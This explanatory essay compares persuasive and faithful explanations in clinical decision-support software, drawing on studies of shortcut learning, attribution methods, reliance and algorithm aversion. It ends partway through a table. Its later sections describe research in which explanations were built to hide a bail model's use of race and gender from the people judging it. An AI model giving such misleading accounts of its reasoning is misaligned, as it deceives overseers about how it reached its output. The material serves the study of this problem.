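# Persuasive and faithful explanations in clinical decision support

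## What an explanation in clinical decision support is, and how it can be judged

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician or a patient advice about a particular case, such as a diagnosis, a risk score or a treatment. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), repeats an older official list of such tools that includes alerts, reminders, order sets and diagnostic support. Hildt's *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) gives examples of machine-learning programs that diagnose breast cancer or melanoma, adjust drug doses or predict how a patient will respond to chemotherapy.

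Some of these programs give advice without explaining it. For example, Hildt describes one in Copenhagen that analyses emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher to a likely cardiac arrest. Many others explain their advice. Some designers and researchers judge an explanation by whether it leads people to accept good advice, and others by whether it accurately reports how the software reached its output. An explanation can persuade people to accept advice while misreporting how the software produced it, so it matters which of the two a study has measured.

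### An invented case

The following case is invented, and so are its numbers. A woman on a hospital ward has a fever and a cough. She is too ill to travel to the radiology department, so a technician takes a chest X-ray at her bedside with a portable scanner, which leaves a small text mark in the corner of the image. A neural network assigns the image an 80% probability of pneumonia. The screen shows the word "pneumonia" and, under it, "consolidation in the right lower lobe". (Consolidation is lung tissue in which fluid has replaced the air. It looks white on an X-ray.)

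The woman does have pneumonia, and her X-ray shows the consolidation. But the output depended mainly on the scanner's mark. The network was trained on the hospital's old X-rays, where the sickest patients had portable scans, so the mark and the disease tended to appear together. If an engineer covers the mark and runs the network again, the probability drops to 15%. If the engineer paints out the consolidation and leaves the mark, the probability drops only to 70%. With both removed, it is 10%.

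Researchers call such a mark a shortcut, meaning a feature that goes along with a disease in the training data without being a sign of it. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) report that one of their networks distinguished ward X-rays from emergency-department X-rays at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York without a single error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, the emergency images carried distinctive text about the portable scanner, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). Zech and colleagues warned that a pneumonia network "could potentially" learn to treat portable scans as a sign of disease, but they did not show that one had.

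They did show the same effect at the level of whole hospitals. They trained a network on a set in which 9.9% of one hospital's images and 0.1% of another's showed pneumonia. They scored networks on a scale where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 means that every image with pneumonia is ranked above every image without it. On new images from those two hospitals, this network scored 0.899, while a network trained on a balanced set scored 0.739. On images from a third hospital, the balanced network did better, scoring 0.732 against 0.641.

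Newer models still have this problem. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, found patterns in a recent chest X-ray model consistent with it relying on chest drains, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. They also found signs of a shortcut based on either the type of scanner or an "R" marker in the corner, but could not tell which. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) reports that "wiring", meaning pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads, was among the top concepts one large model used to separate abnormal chest X-rays from normal ones.

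### The main kinds of explanation

Hildt distinguishes models that people can follow by design, such as a short decision tree, from post-hoc explanations, which are produced after the output is fixed, often by a separate method or model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is itself a claim that somebody has to check, so the distinction is less firm than it sounds.

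Regulators use a broader notion of explanation. Under US law, decision-support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device only if, among other conditions, a professional can independently review the basis of its recommendations. The FDA recommends that makers describe the software's inputs, general method, data and validation results, and that the output flag issues such as missing values. Most of this information describes the product and is the same for every patient. (Software that analyses medical images, like the invented network, remains a regulated device whatever it displays.) The explanations discussed below each concern a single output.

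A saliency map is a coloured overlay on the parts of an image that most affected the output, by some measure. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), a study of chest X-ray advice, used a common method named Grad-CAM to make its saliency maps. The study's network condenses an X-ray into 1,024 small maps, each a grid of 7 by 7 numbers. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly the score for, say, pneumonia would respond to a small change in each of these maps, and uses that as the map's weight. It then adds up the weighted maps, discards negative values and stretches the result over the X-ray. The overlay is coarse because the grid is only 7 by 7. A bright patch over the right lower lobe also doesn't show what about the lobe mattered.

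Feature attributions put a number on each input. The best-known method, SHAP, borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a payout among players who earned it together. For feature *i* among *n* features, the value is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where *S* runs over every set of the other features, |S| is the number of features in it, and *v* is the model's output when only those features are present. In words: add the features one at a time, in every possible order, and average the change that feature *i* makes when it arrives. In the invented case the mark adds 60 points if it comes first (10% to 70%) and 65 if it comes after the consolidation (15% to 80%), so its value is 62.5. The consolidation adds 5 or 10 points and gets 7.5. Together they account for the 70 points between 10% and 80%. With hundreds of features nobody can run every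 combination, so programs take samples. They also need a stand-in for a "missing" piece of the image, and the choice affects the numbers.

A related method, LIME, fits a simple model to the complicated model's behaviour near one case and reports the simple model's weights. Hildt notes that such an approximation may misdescribe the original model. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) observes that even an exact attribution ranks the features without revealing what association the model has learned between them and the disease.

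Software can also retrieve similar cases. It compares the network's internal numerical summary of the new X-ray with stored summaries of old ones and shows the closest matches with their confirmed diagnoses. In the invented case, the matches might well be other portable scans of people with pneumonia. A doctor would look at the lungs, find them convincing, and not notice the text in the corners.

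Rationales are explanations in ordinary sentences. Kayser and colleagues trained a text generator on sentences from radiologists' reports. The generator received the network's predicted label and internal summary of the image, and wrote a sentence to match them. Large language models write rationales without being asked, often as a chain of thought, which is step-by-step text written before or along with an answer. When the steps come first, they become part of the input from which the model produces the answer, so they can influence it. Afolabi and colleagues, among others, have used medical questions to test whether they do.

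### Right, correct, plausible, persuasive, faithful

Five separate judgements apply to the sentence about the right lower lobe, and each needs its own kind of check.

The advice is right if the patient has pneumonia, which later tests can settle. The explanation is correct if its medical statements about the case are true, whether or not they influenced the model. Kayser and colleagues had three radiologists rate this correctness on a seven-point scale, and they define it separately from plausibility and faithfulness, the two properties that Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish. Plausibility, in Jacovi and Goldberg's words, is "how convincing the interpretation is to humans". Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what led the model to its output. An explanation is persuasive if it makes readers more likely to accept the advice. Jacovi and Goldberg mention that some authors use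 "persuasiveness" as another name for plausibility, but the terms are worth keeping separate because what people find sensible can differ from what they then do. Researchers can measure plausibility by asking readers, but to measure persuasion they have to compare the decisions of readers who saw the explanation with those of readers who did not.

Small changes to the invented case show how all five differ. Most of the rows below use a second patient, a man with heart failure and no pneumonia. His scan has the portable scanner's mark, so the network again outputs pneumonia.

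| Version of the case | Advice right | Correct | Plausible | Persuasive | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original: the woman has pneumonia, and the text cites her consolidation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly not |
| The woman again; the text cites a mass in the left lung, and anyone can see there is none | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| The man; the text says "enlarged heart", which is true but no reason to diagnose pneumonia | No | Yes | No | No | No |
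| The man; the text cites a consolidation he does not have. Doctors find it sensible, but a CT scan has already ruled out pneumonia | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| The man; the text is a long, garbled and false paragraph. Hurried doctors skip it, yet accept advice more often when a paragraph is there | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| The man; the text says "portable-scanner mark in the corner" | No | No medical statement | No | No | Yes |

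The hardest failure to notice is a true statement about a medical finding that had no effect on the output. Suppose the rationale for the woman's X-ray also mentions a little fluid around the right lung. The fluid is there and a radiologist would cite it too, but editing it out of the image leaves the probability at exactly 80%. Checking the statement against the X-ray cannot expose this failure, because the statement is accurate.

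A faithful explanation can lead a sensible doctor to discount the advice and reject a correct diagnosis. This could happen if the screen showed the last row's text for the woman instead of the man. A faithful explanation can also be medically false. A different network, one that doesn't rely on the scanner, might respond to a white patch at the base of the lung and classify it as consolidation when it is really collapsed lung. "Consolidation in the right lower lobe" would then faithfully describe how the network reached a mistaken diagnosis.

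The table's entry for the original case is "mostly not" because the consolidation did contribute a little. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness comes in degrees, since any explanation short of the full computation loses something, and that every method would fail a strict yes-or-no standard. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because someone who already understood the model would not need one. Readers rate plausibility instead. One alternative is to erase from the input whatever the explanation names and see whether the output changes, as the engineer did with the mark. This test is still indirect, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that different tests of faithfulness rest on different assumptions and can reach different conclusions about the same explanation.

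### Text from a second model

In one common arrangement, a second model writes the rationale from only the X-ray and the first network's label, "pneumonia". No experiment is needed to rule out this rationale as a report of how the first network reached its label, because the second model receives nothing else from that network. Experimenters in radiology and dermatology have shown readers similar text generated from a label.

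Suppose two networks both label the woman's X-ray as pneumonia, network A because of the scanner's mark and network B because of the consolidation. The second model receives the same image and label in either case, so it has no basis for explaining A's output differently from B's. If it writes "consolidation in the right lower lobe", the sentence happens to fit B but misdescribes A. Better medical knowledge would help the second model judge why a radiologist would diagnose pneumonia here, but not why network A's score was high.

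A and B agree only on this X-ray. Covering the mark lowers A's output to 15% and leaves B's unchanged. They can therefore work differently without violating the assumption that two networks with the same outputs work in the same way, because that assumption concerns predictions in general. Jacovi and Goldberg list a similar assumption among those behind existing tests of faithfulness.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites a related check from earlier work, which replaces the model's weights with random numbers. If a method still gives the same explanation, it explains nothing about the model. A writer that sees only the image and the label fails this check whenever the randomized model outputs the same label as the original.

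The argument has limits. A second model that had studied thousands of network A's outputs might correctly infer that A favours portable scans, and report it. That inference could be valuable, but it would need testing like any other hypothesis. The generator in Kayser and colleagues' study is also a less extreme case, because it shares the classifier's internal summary of the image and so has some of the information the classifier used. But it learned to write the sentences radiologists write, and that training does not reward it for naming the features that affected the classifier's score.

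### Appropriate reliance

What a hospital wants from the doctor is appropriate reliance: accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, turned this into two measurements. Each participant decides alone, sees the advice, then decides again. Cases where the person and the software agreed from the start drop out, since they cannot show who relied on whom. Two ratios remain:

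- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong and the advice right, the share in which the person switched to the advice.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was right and the advice wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

Ideally, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance would both be 100%. In their experiment, 200 online participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake, and half of them saw which words had influenced the software. These highlights raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%. Relative self-reliance went from 71.9% to 69.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, though with samples of this size the data are also consistent with a real fall of up to about ten points. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a clearer divergence between the two ratios. Explanations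 with examples led people to accept correct advice more often than feature-based explanations did, but also to reject wrong advice less often than people who saw no explanation.

Trust is also distinct from reliance, because it is an attitude rather than a behaviour. People sometimes follow an adviser they distrust or overrule one they trust. In the hotel experiment, trust ratings barely differed between the groups (4.45 and 4.40 out of 7), even though the uptake of good advice rose. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and made the same criticism of counting how often people agree with the software or switch to its answer, since neither count shows whether the software was right. Only two of the 22 experiments recruited domain experts or experienced AI users.

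Acceptance can be a misleading measure of explanations because it can rise, along with accuracy, without doctors getting better at telling good advice from bad. Suppose the network advises on whether each of 100 patients has pneumonia, and is right about 80. Without explanations, doctors accept 60% of its advice, whether right or wrong. They accept 48 pieces of right advice and reject 8 pieces of wrong advice, for 56 correct diagnoses. With explanations, they accept 90%, again regardless of whether the advice is right. They now accept 72 pieces of right advice and reject 2 pieces of wrong advice, for 74 correct diagnoses, but they catch only a quarter as many of the network's errors. If the network had been right about only 40 patients, the same explanations would have cut correct diagnoses from 48 to 42. Schoeffer and colleagues make the general point in *On the Interdependence of Reliance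 Behavior and Accuracy* that following recommendations more "blindly" can raise expected accuracy with no gain in discernment.

This happens outside arithmetic too. In the *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) experiment, adding explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect of explanations on whether participants followed the advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice, and the paper cautions against taking the gain as evidence that participants got better at telling right advice from wrong.

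Even if explanations helped users tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones, that would not prove the explanations were faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and so make better decisions, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

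## The case for explanations that win acceptance

A correct diagnosis does a patient no good if the doctor dismisses it. The case for persuasive explanations starts from there, and at its strongest it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The software's advice is better, on average, than what the doctor or patient would decide without it.
2. People often reject such advice.
3. Explanations make people more likely to accept it.
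4. Designers should therefore choose the explanations that do most to raise acceptance.

This argument does not depend on faithfulness. If a sentence about consolidation persuades a doctor to start antibiotics for a woman who has pneumonia, the patient benefits whether or not the consolidation had much effect on the network's output. Advocates also do not have to defend lying, because designers can require every medical statement in an explanation to be true and still choose the true statements that doctors find most convincing.

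Evidence has long supported the first premise. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites a meta-analysis from 2000 of 136 studies of predictions about human health and behaviour, in which formulas outperformed human forecasters by 10% on average. But that average covers many tasks and predates the neural networks in today's hospitals. It doesn't establish whether a given product outperforms the doctors on a given ward, and the answer can change from one hospital to the next, as it did for the chest X-ray network that scored well at two hospitals and poorly at a third.

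### Whether people reject good advice

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when that advice is better than one's own judgment. Dietvorst and colleagues suspected that it develops when people see the algorithm make a mistake, and ran five experiments to test this.

In the first experiment, 361 people acted as business-school admissions officers. They read facts about real past applicants, such as test scores and interview quality, and forecast how each later ranked among classmates. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same facts. Before the paid round, one group saw 15 of the model's forecasts and the true results, a second made 15 forecasts and then saw the true results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus, which was a dollar for each of ten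 forecasts within five percentiles of the truth.

The model's forecasts were worth $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for people's own, yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. People who had seen only their own forecasts, which had larger errors, were not reliably less confident in their own forecasts.

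The effect appeared again in two of the later experiments, with 410 and 1,036 online participants, where the model had a much bigger advantage. Participants ranked US states by their number of departing air passengers, and their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across the five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both forecasters saw the model do better, but as a group they were still less likely to bet on it than people who had never seen it forecast.

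Participants also expected far too much. In the largest experiment, people who had seen no forecasts thought the model would rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only 6 correctly. Dietvorst and colleagues don't think a demand for perfection explains everything, though. Seeing the model's errors had a modest effect even among people who thought it more likely than themselves to get a state exactly right. Of these people, 55% of those who had seen the errors still bet on the model, compared with 63% of those who had not.

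Clinicians sometimes react the same way. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 57 studies, describes some in which trust collapsed after clinicians saw errors, even though the software was performing within its expected range. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024) cites a radiotherapy case in which clinicians' use of AI-generated treatment plans declined in real practice, although the plans had proved efficient.

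#### Giving people some control

The same three researchers then looked for a remedy. In the first experiment of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), 288 people forecast how 20 high-school students had scored on a maths test. They could use a statistical model that they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. Of those who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model. This rose to 73% among those who could overrule it for 10 of the 20 students, and to 76% among those who could adjust every forecast by up to 10 percentiles, who moved the forecasts by less than 5 on average. People who could change the forecasts in either way also forecast more accurately than people who could not. A later experiment found that the size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered.

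This result supports the argument by confirming that people turn down good forecasts, but weakens it by showing that acceptance more than doubled without an explanation of any forecast. Doctors already have this kind of control, since they can overrule decision support whenever they like. Their situation is most like that of a fourth group, who saw the model's forecast for each student and could use it as much as they wanted. This group's final forecasts differed from the model's by 8 percentiles on average, compared with almost 19 in the all-or-nothing group, where people made their own forecasts without seeing the model's.

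#### Patients

Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, summarise the experiments on patients' choices that they had published a year earlier. Participants were less likely to use care from an AI provider than from a comparable human one, and they would pay more to switch from the AI to the human than the other way round. In one experiment, they chose among providers that differed in type, accuracy (81%, 84% or 87%) and price ($20, $40 or $60). The type of provider mattered most, with an average weight of −29.78 for being automated. Accuracy was close behind at 26.54, and cost had a weight of −2.24.

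Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, highlighted three of these experiments in which the AI was sometimes the more accurate option. Participants rated their preference on a seven-point scale, with 4 for indifference and higher numbers favouring the AI. For skin-cancer screening, the average rating was 4.64 when the AI was slightly more accurate and 5.97 when it was much more accurate. Longoni and colleagues accept that good performance can outweigh resistance, but claim that a given advantage in accuracy wins over fewer people when the provider is a machine.

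They also found that the resistance disappeared under some conditions, including when a human oversaw the AI's decisions. Most clinical decision support has this oversight, so the experiments are better evidence about AI that replaces doctors than about AI that advises them.

#### People who prefer algorithms

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite of aversion. Their participants made an estimate, received advice and then gave a final estimate. Everyone in an experiment got identical advice, but some were told that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The outcome was the weight on advice:

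weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

The weight a person gives to advice is 0% if they ignore it and 100% if they adopt it completely. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. The advice was 163 pounds and the true answer was 164. Participants gave the advice a weight of 45% when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from other people. The gap was similar for forecasts of pop-chart positions (37% against 21%) and of romantic attraction (38% against 26%). When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, the researchers on average predicted aversion to the algorithm.

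Timing explains much of the conflict with Dietvorst's results. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, and Dietvorst's participants also tended to prefer the model or be indifferent before they saw any results. The alternative to the algorithm matters too. When Logg and colleagues had people choose whose estimate would determine their bonus, 88% chose an algorithm over another participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves. Medical care may also differ from pop charts because patients worry that a machine will neglect what is unique about them, as Longoni and colleagues found.

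Expertise also lowers acceptance. Logg and colleagues gave the same forecasting questions to 301 members of the public and 70 US national-security professionals. The professionals gave little weight to advice, whether it came from an algorithm or from other people, and with algorithmic advice they were less accurate than the public.

The second premise is more plausible for doctors than for the public, because doctors are experts with opinions of their own and see the software's mistakes week after week. But doctors and the national-security professionals may both be reluctant to take advice from anyone, in which case "aversion to algorithms" is the wrong name for it.

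Even people who favour algorithms can rely on them too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues explained that the algorithm's advice was based on 314 people's estimates. They reckoned that participants should have replaced their own single guess with the advice, but participants gave the advice a weight of 34%.

### Whether explanations raise acceptance

None of these experiments tested explanations. Dietvorst and colleagues thought that transparency might make people more comfortable with an algorithm or might make it obvious that the algorithm will err.

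The most direct test with doctors is *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025). Its 63 participants were surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. They read short patient cases and made a decision before and after seeing the software's advice. The advice was presented as the result alone, the result with SHAP values, or the result with SHAP values and an explanation in clinical terms. Acceptance, again measured by weight of advice, was highest with the clinical explanation. Doctors who accepted more of the advice also tended to report more trust and satisfaction.

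This supports the third premise and suggests that something other than a list of attribution scores persuades doctors. The implications for faithfulness depend on where the clinical text came from. If a clinician wrote reasons for a recommendation the software had already made, the text was a medical case for the advice and would match the model's workings only by chance. If a program translated the SHAP values into sentences, the text would be about as faithful as the values. Doctors might find either version equally convincing, so a rise in acceptance does not show which version was used.

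Like simpler counts of acceptance, weight of advice does not reflect whether the advice was right. To find out what effect an explanation has when the software is wrong, researchers have to include wrong advice on purpose and report those results separately.

A small Italian project shows why that matters. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* describes how ten experienced clinicians evaluated SHAP and two other kinds of explanation for software that predicts whether a COVID-19 patient needs hospital care. According to Orlowska, whose thesis comes from the same project, the clinicians followed the software's predictions 86% of the time, although only half of the predictions in the study were correct. The explanations may not have caused this, since people also follow wrong advice that comes without explanations (automation bias). But a designer who measured only acceptance would have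 counted 86% as a success.

#### Trust

Most other studies of clinicians have measured trust, which matters to this argument only if it leads to acceptance. It seems to, since the review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) found that clinicians' trust and other attitudes consistently predicted whether they accepted recommendations.

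It is less certain whether explanations raise trust. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) screened 778 articles and found 10 that measured this with practising clinicians. Five reported more trust with explanations, three found no effect, and in two the result depended on the explanation. The evidence is weak on both sides, because every study had at least a moderate risk of bias and one of the three that found no effect had only two physicians. A larger and more recent review of medical imaging, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), is more favourable. Of its 33 assessments, 24 reported higher trust or confidence and seven reported mixed effects.

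One study that Rosenbacke and colleagues reviewed suggests a reason for the mixed results. Its interviews with physicians and pharmacists in cancer care showed that some skipped the explanations because they seemed redundant or slowed the decision down. Others used them mainly to confirm what they already thought.

Rezaeian and colleagues added explanation in stages. Their 28 clinicians diagnosed breast images as healthy, benign or malignant, ten at a time, first without help and then with advice from software that was 81% accurate. The advice was at first only a label. Later stages added, in order, a probability for each diagnosis, an estimate of the tumour's location, and areas of high and low confidence within that location. More explanation did not always bring more trust or better diagnoses. However, everyone went through the stages in the same order, so practice or tiredness could have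 hidden a benefit or created the appearance of one. A probability and a location also give little indication of why the software chose its label.

Studies that ask health professionals what would earn their trust also reach different results. *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, found explainability foundational for building clinicians' trust. In *Towards HCXAI*, Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez (2026) questioned 41 professionals, who ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability as reasons to trust a system, though they still wanted explanations to support their own decisions. Cadena-Yanez and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents were concentrated in the Spanish region of Navarra and may have been unusually interested in AI. People's rankings can also differ from what actually affects their trust.

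Explanations that raise trust can be a reason for concern. If doctors judged software more by its explanations than by its accuracy, they could trust a mediocre product over an excellent one because its explanations were better. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (2026) raises the possibility that well-designed explanations may partly make up for trust lost to unreliable performance. That would help if a doctor had overreacted to one mistake, but if the software really is unreliable, restoring trust would weaken a useful warning.

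### When higher acceptance helps

Even if all three premises hold, the benefit can be small. Suppose that, for a yes-or-no diagnosis, software is correct for 85 of 100 patients and doctors working alone are correct for 80. The software and the doctors agree on 75 patients and are correct for 70 of them. They disagree on the other 25, where the software is correct for 15 and the doctors for 10.

If the doctors accept the software's diagnosis in 40% of disagreements, whether or not it is right, they make 82 correct diagnoses. If persuasive explanations raise that share to 80%, the doctors make 84. The gain is the rise in acceptance multiplied by the number of extra patients the software alone would diagnose correctly compared with the doctors alone, here 40% of 5, or 2 patients. Doctors who could tell which side was right in each disagreement would make 95 correct diagnoses.

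So the argument is strongest where the software is far better than its users, as in the air-passenger experiments, and weak where the two are close. If the software's accuracy fell to 75 in a new hospital, and the doctors there still got 80, the same explanations would lead to 2 fewer correct diagnoses instead of 2 more. The acceptance figures would look just as good as before, and a company that used acceptance to train its explanations would have no sign that anything was wrong.

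The calculation assumes that explanations raise acceptance of right and wrong advice equally. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) gives this some support, noting that almost every type of explanation has changed how much weight clinicians give to AI advice without necessarily helping them tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. But in some studies in the review of AI-assisted decisions, explanations raised trust in highly effective systems and lowered it in error-prone ones. An explanation that did this reliably would be worth having on any view, but a designer who selected for acceptance alone might discard it because it would sometimes lower acceptance.

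### Doctors' own after-the-fact reasons

A doctor who sees a reason printed under a diagnosis will probably assume that the software used it to reach the diagnosis, but with a persuasive explanation that may be false. Advocates can answer that doctors' own explanations have the same limitation. An experienced doctor may recognise pneumonia at a glance and only afterwards write "fever, cough, consolidation" in the notes. Nobody can verify that this list matches how the doctor reached the diagnosis. Colleagues accept it because they can look at the temperature chart and the X-ray and judge whether those findings support the diagnosis. They can check a correct explanation from software in the same way, however the software produced it.

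Two studies lend this answer some support. In the HIV study, *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, clinicians wanted to know why the software had flagged a patient as high risk so that they could decide whether and how to act. The study argues that clinicians in such settings must be able to justify AI decisions to themselves and to their patients. *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) found that people resist medical AI partly because they find algorithms hard to understand and partly because they overestimate how well they understand human doctors' decisions. Requiring faithful explanations from software but not from doctors may therefore hold software to a standard that doctors only appear to meet.

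The main reply is that a colleague can be questioned and held responsible. Someone who doubts the diagnosis can ask the doctor why she ruled out heart failure, or what test result would change her mind. She may realise she has no good answer and withdraw the diagnosis. If she was careless, her hospital or a court can hold her to account. None of this is possible with a sentence that a second model wrote from the first network's output, "pneumonia". Questioning the second model would produce more text about pneumonia but wouldn't change the first network's output.

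Language models that both diagnose and converse weaken part of this reply, because a good question can lead them to revise their answer. They don't affect the part about responsibility, which still falls on the doctor who accepted the advice, the hospital that bought the software and the company that made it. The doctor has to defend her decision with reasons that she did not come up with and that may not have influenced the advice.

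Also, a clinician who checks an explanation against the chart verifies only what it mentions. Suppose a patient has three findings that suggest pneumonia and five that suggest heart failure. An explanation that lists only the first three will match the chart but still point the clinician towards the wrong diagnosis. Listing the other five would help her, but she would accept the advice less often, so a designer who includes them is putting another goal ahead of acceptance.

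## The case for explanations that report how the output was reached

A doctor who learned that the scanner's mark had produced most of the woman's 80% would treat the word "pneumonia" on the screen differently from one who thought the network had found the consolidation. Advocates of faithful explanations give four main arguments that doctors, hospitals and patients should know what produced an output. Two are about finding mistakes, and the other two, about deception and responsibility, apply even when the advice is right.

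### Catching an error in one patient's case

The simplest argument goes like this:

1. Software sometimes gives wrong advice because it relied on something with no bearing on the patient's illness.
2. A faithful explanation names what it relied on.
3. A doctor who sees an irrelevant reason can set the advice aside and judge for herself.
4. Faithful explanations therefore help doctors avoid some errors that they would otherwise accept.

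The X-ray of the man with heart failure also has the portable scanner's mark. If the screen shows "portable-scanner mark in the corner", his doctor has no reason to believe the pneumonia diagnosis. If it shows "consolidation in the right lower lobe", she will look at a lung that heart failure may already have made hazy, and she may think she sees consolidation there.

However, a bad reason can come with good advice, as it did for the woman. Say the network labels 100 X-rays as pneumonia. For 70 of them it relied on the lungs and was right about 63. For the other 30 it relied on the mark and was right about 15. A doctor who accepts every label gets 78 right. If she sets aside only the 30 labels based on the mark and judges those X-rays herself, with 80% accuracy, she gets 63 plus 24, or 87. But if the network had been right about 27 of those 30, accepting every label would have given her 90,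 three more than she got by acting on the faithful explanation.

Defenders of faithful explanations can reply that advice based on the mark could be that accurate only if nearly all those patients had pneumonia, and that staff could learn this from the ward's own records without any software. The doctor also already knows that her patient was too ill to leave the ward, so she counts that fact twice if she treats the network's output as a second opinion on the lungs.

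Clinicians would still miss many errors even if explanations were faithful. When a network mistakes a collapsed lung for consolidation, the reason for its answer is plausible, and a faithful report of that reason would not alert anyone who made the same mistake.

Doctors also need time to read an explanation. Hildt describes a randomised trial of the Copenhagen software that listens to emergency calls. The software recognised cardiac arrests faster than the dispatchers and missed fewer of them, but dispatchers who received its unexplained alerts did not recognise significantly more arrests than dispatchers working alone. Hildt thinks the lack of an explanation and the many false alarms may each have led dispatchers to neglect the alerts. No study has investigated the reasons. Even if the alerts had come with explanations, a dispatcher with a caller on the line could not have read much.

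### Exposing a shortcut, or reliance on a patient's group

Explanations can also help people judge a whole model:

1. A model can score well in tests while relying on a shortcut, or on a characteristic such as race.
2. The shortcut may fail at the next hospital, and reliance on race may mean worse care for some patients.
3. An overall accuracy figure reveals neither problem.
4. Faithful explanations, compared across many patients, can reveal both.

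Explanations of how the output was reached are mainly for engineers, hospital committees and regulators, and the doctor at the bedside need never see them. To be faithful, they must identify the features behind the model's outputs, because an explanation can reproduce those outputs almost perfectly and still hide the features. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) gave an early demonstration of this.

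They studied explanations that approximate a complicated model with a short set of if-then rules. Engineers usually judge such rules by their fidelity:

fidelity = 1 − average of ℓ(E(x), B(x)),

where B(x) is the model's output for case *x*, E(x) is the output the rules would give, and ℓ is 1 when the two differ and 0 when they agree. Fidelity is then the share of cases on which the rules and the model agree.

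Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still name the wrong feature. Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, always have the same value. The model outputs 1 when x₂ is at least 0, and the explanation outputs 1 when x₁ is at least 0. They agree on every case, although the model never uses x₁. In the invented hospital, if every patient with the scanner's mark had low blood oxygen and nobody else did, "low blood oxygen" would perfectly reproduce the outputs of a model that used only the mark. An engineer could discover the difference by covering the mark, but not by comparing outputs on the hospital's existing records.

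Exact duplicates are rare, but a looser condition is enough. Call an explanation acceptable if it includes the features people want to see and omits the ones they object to. An acceptable but misleading explanation of an untrustworthy model exists whenever

L(E, B) + 2ε_R + ε_A ≤ ε₊.

L(E, B) is the mismatch between the model and its best explanation of any kind. ε_R is the mismatch between the model and the best acceptable substitute for it, ε_A is the mismatch added by requiring an acceptable explanation of that substitute, and ε₊ is the largest mismatch users will tolerate. The terms on the left are small when the forbidden features can be inferred from the permitted ones, as race can be from a postcode.

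#### The bail experiment

Lakkaraju and Bastani then tested this on people. They used records of about 32,000 defendants whom US courts had released on bail, with 37 features for each. They asked 47 law students which features a model should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. The students objected most to race and gender, and they most wanted the model to use previous jail terms and failures to appear in court.

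The researchers deliberately built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two wanted features. It was right for 83% of the defendants in the test set. They then wrote three explanations of it with a program that searches for simple rules that closely match the model's outputs. To hide race and gender, they removed every candidate rule that mentioned them. To bring in the wanted features, they gave the search a bonus for each one it included.

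Forty-one of the students took part in the main study. Each saw either the model's real rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail and court history | Agreement with the model | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's real rules | Shown | Absent | 100% | 9.1% |
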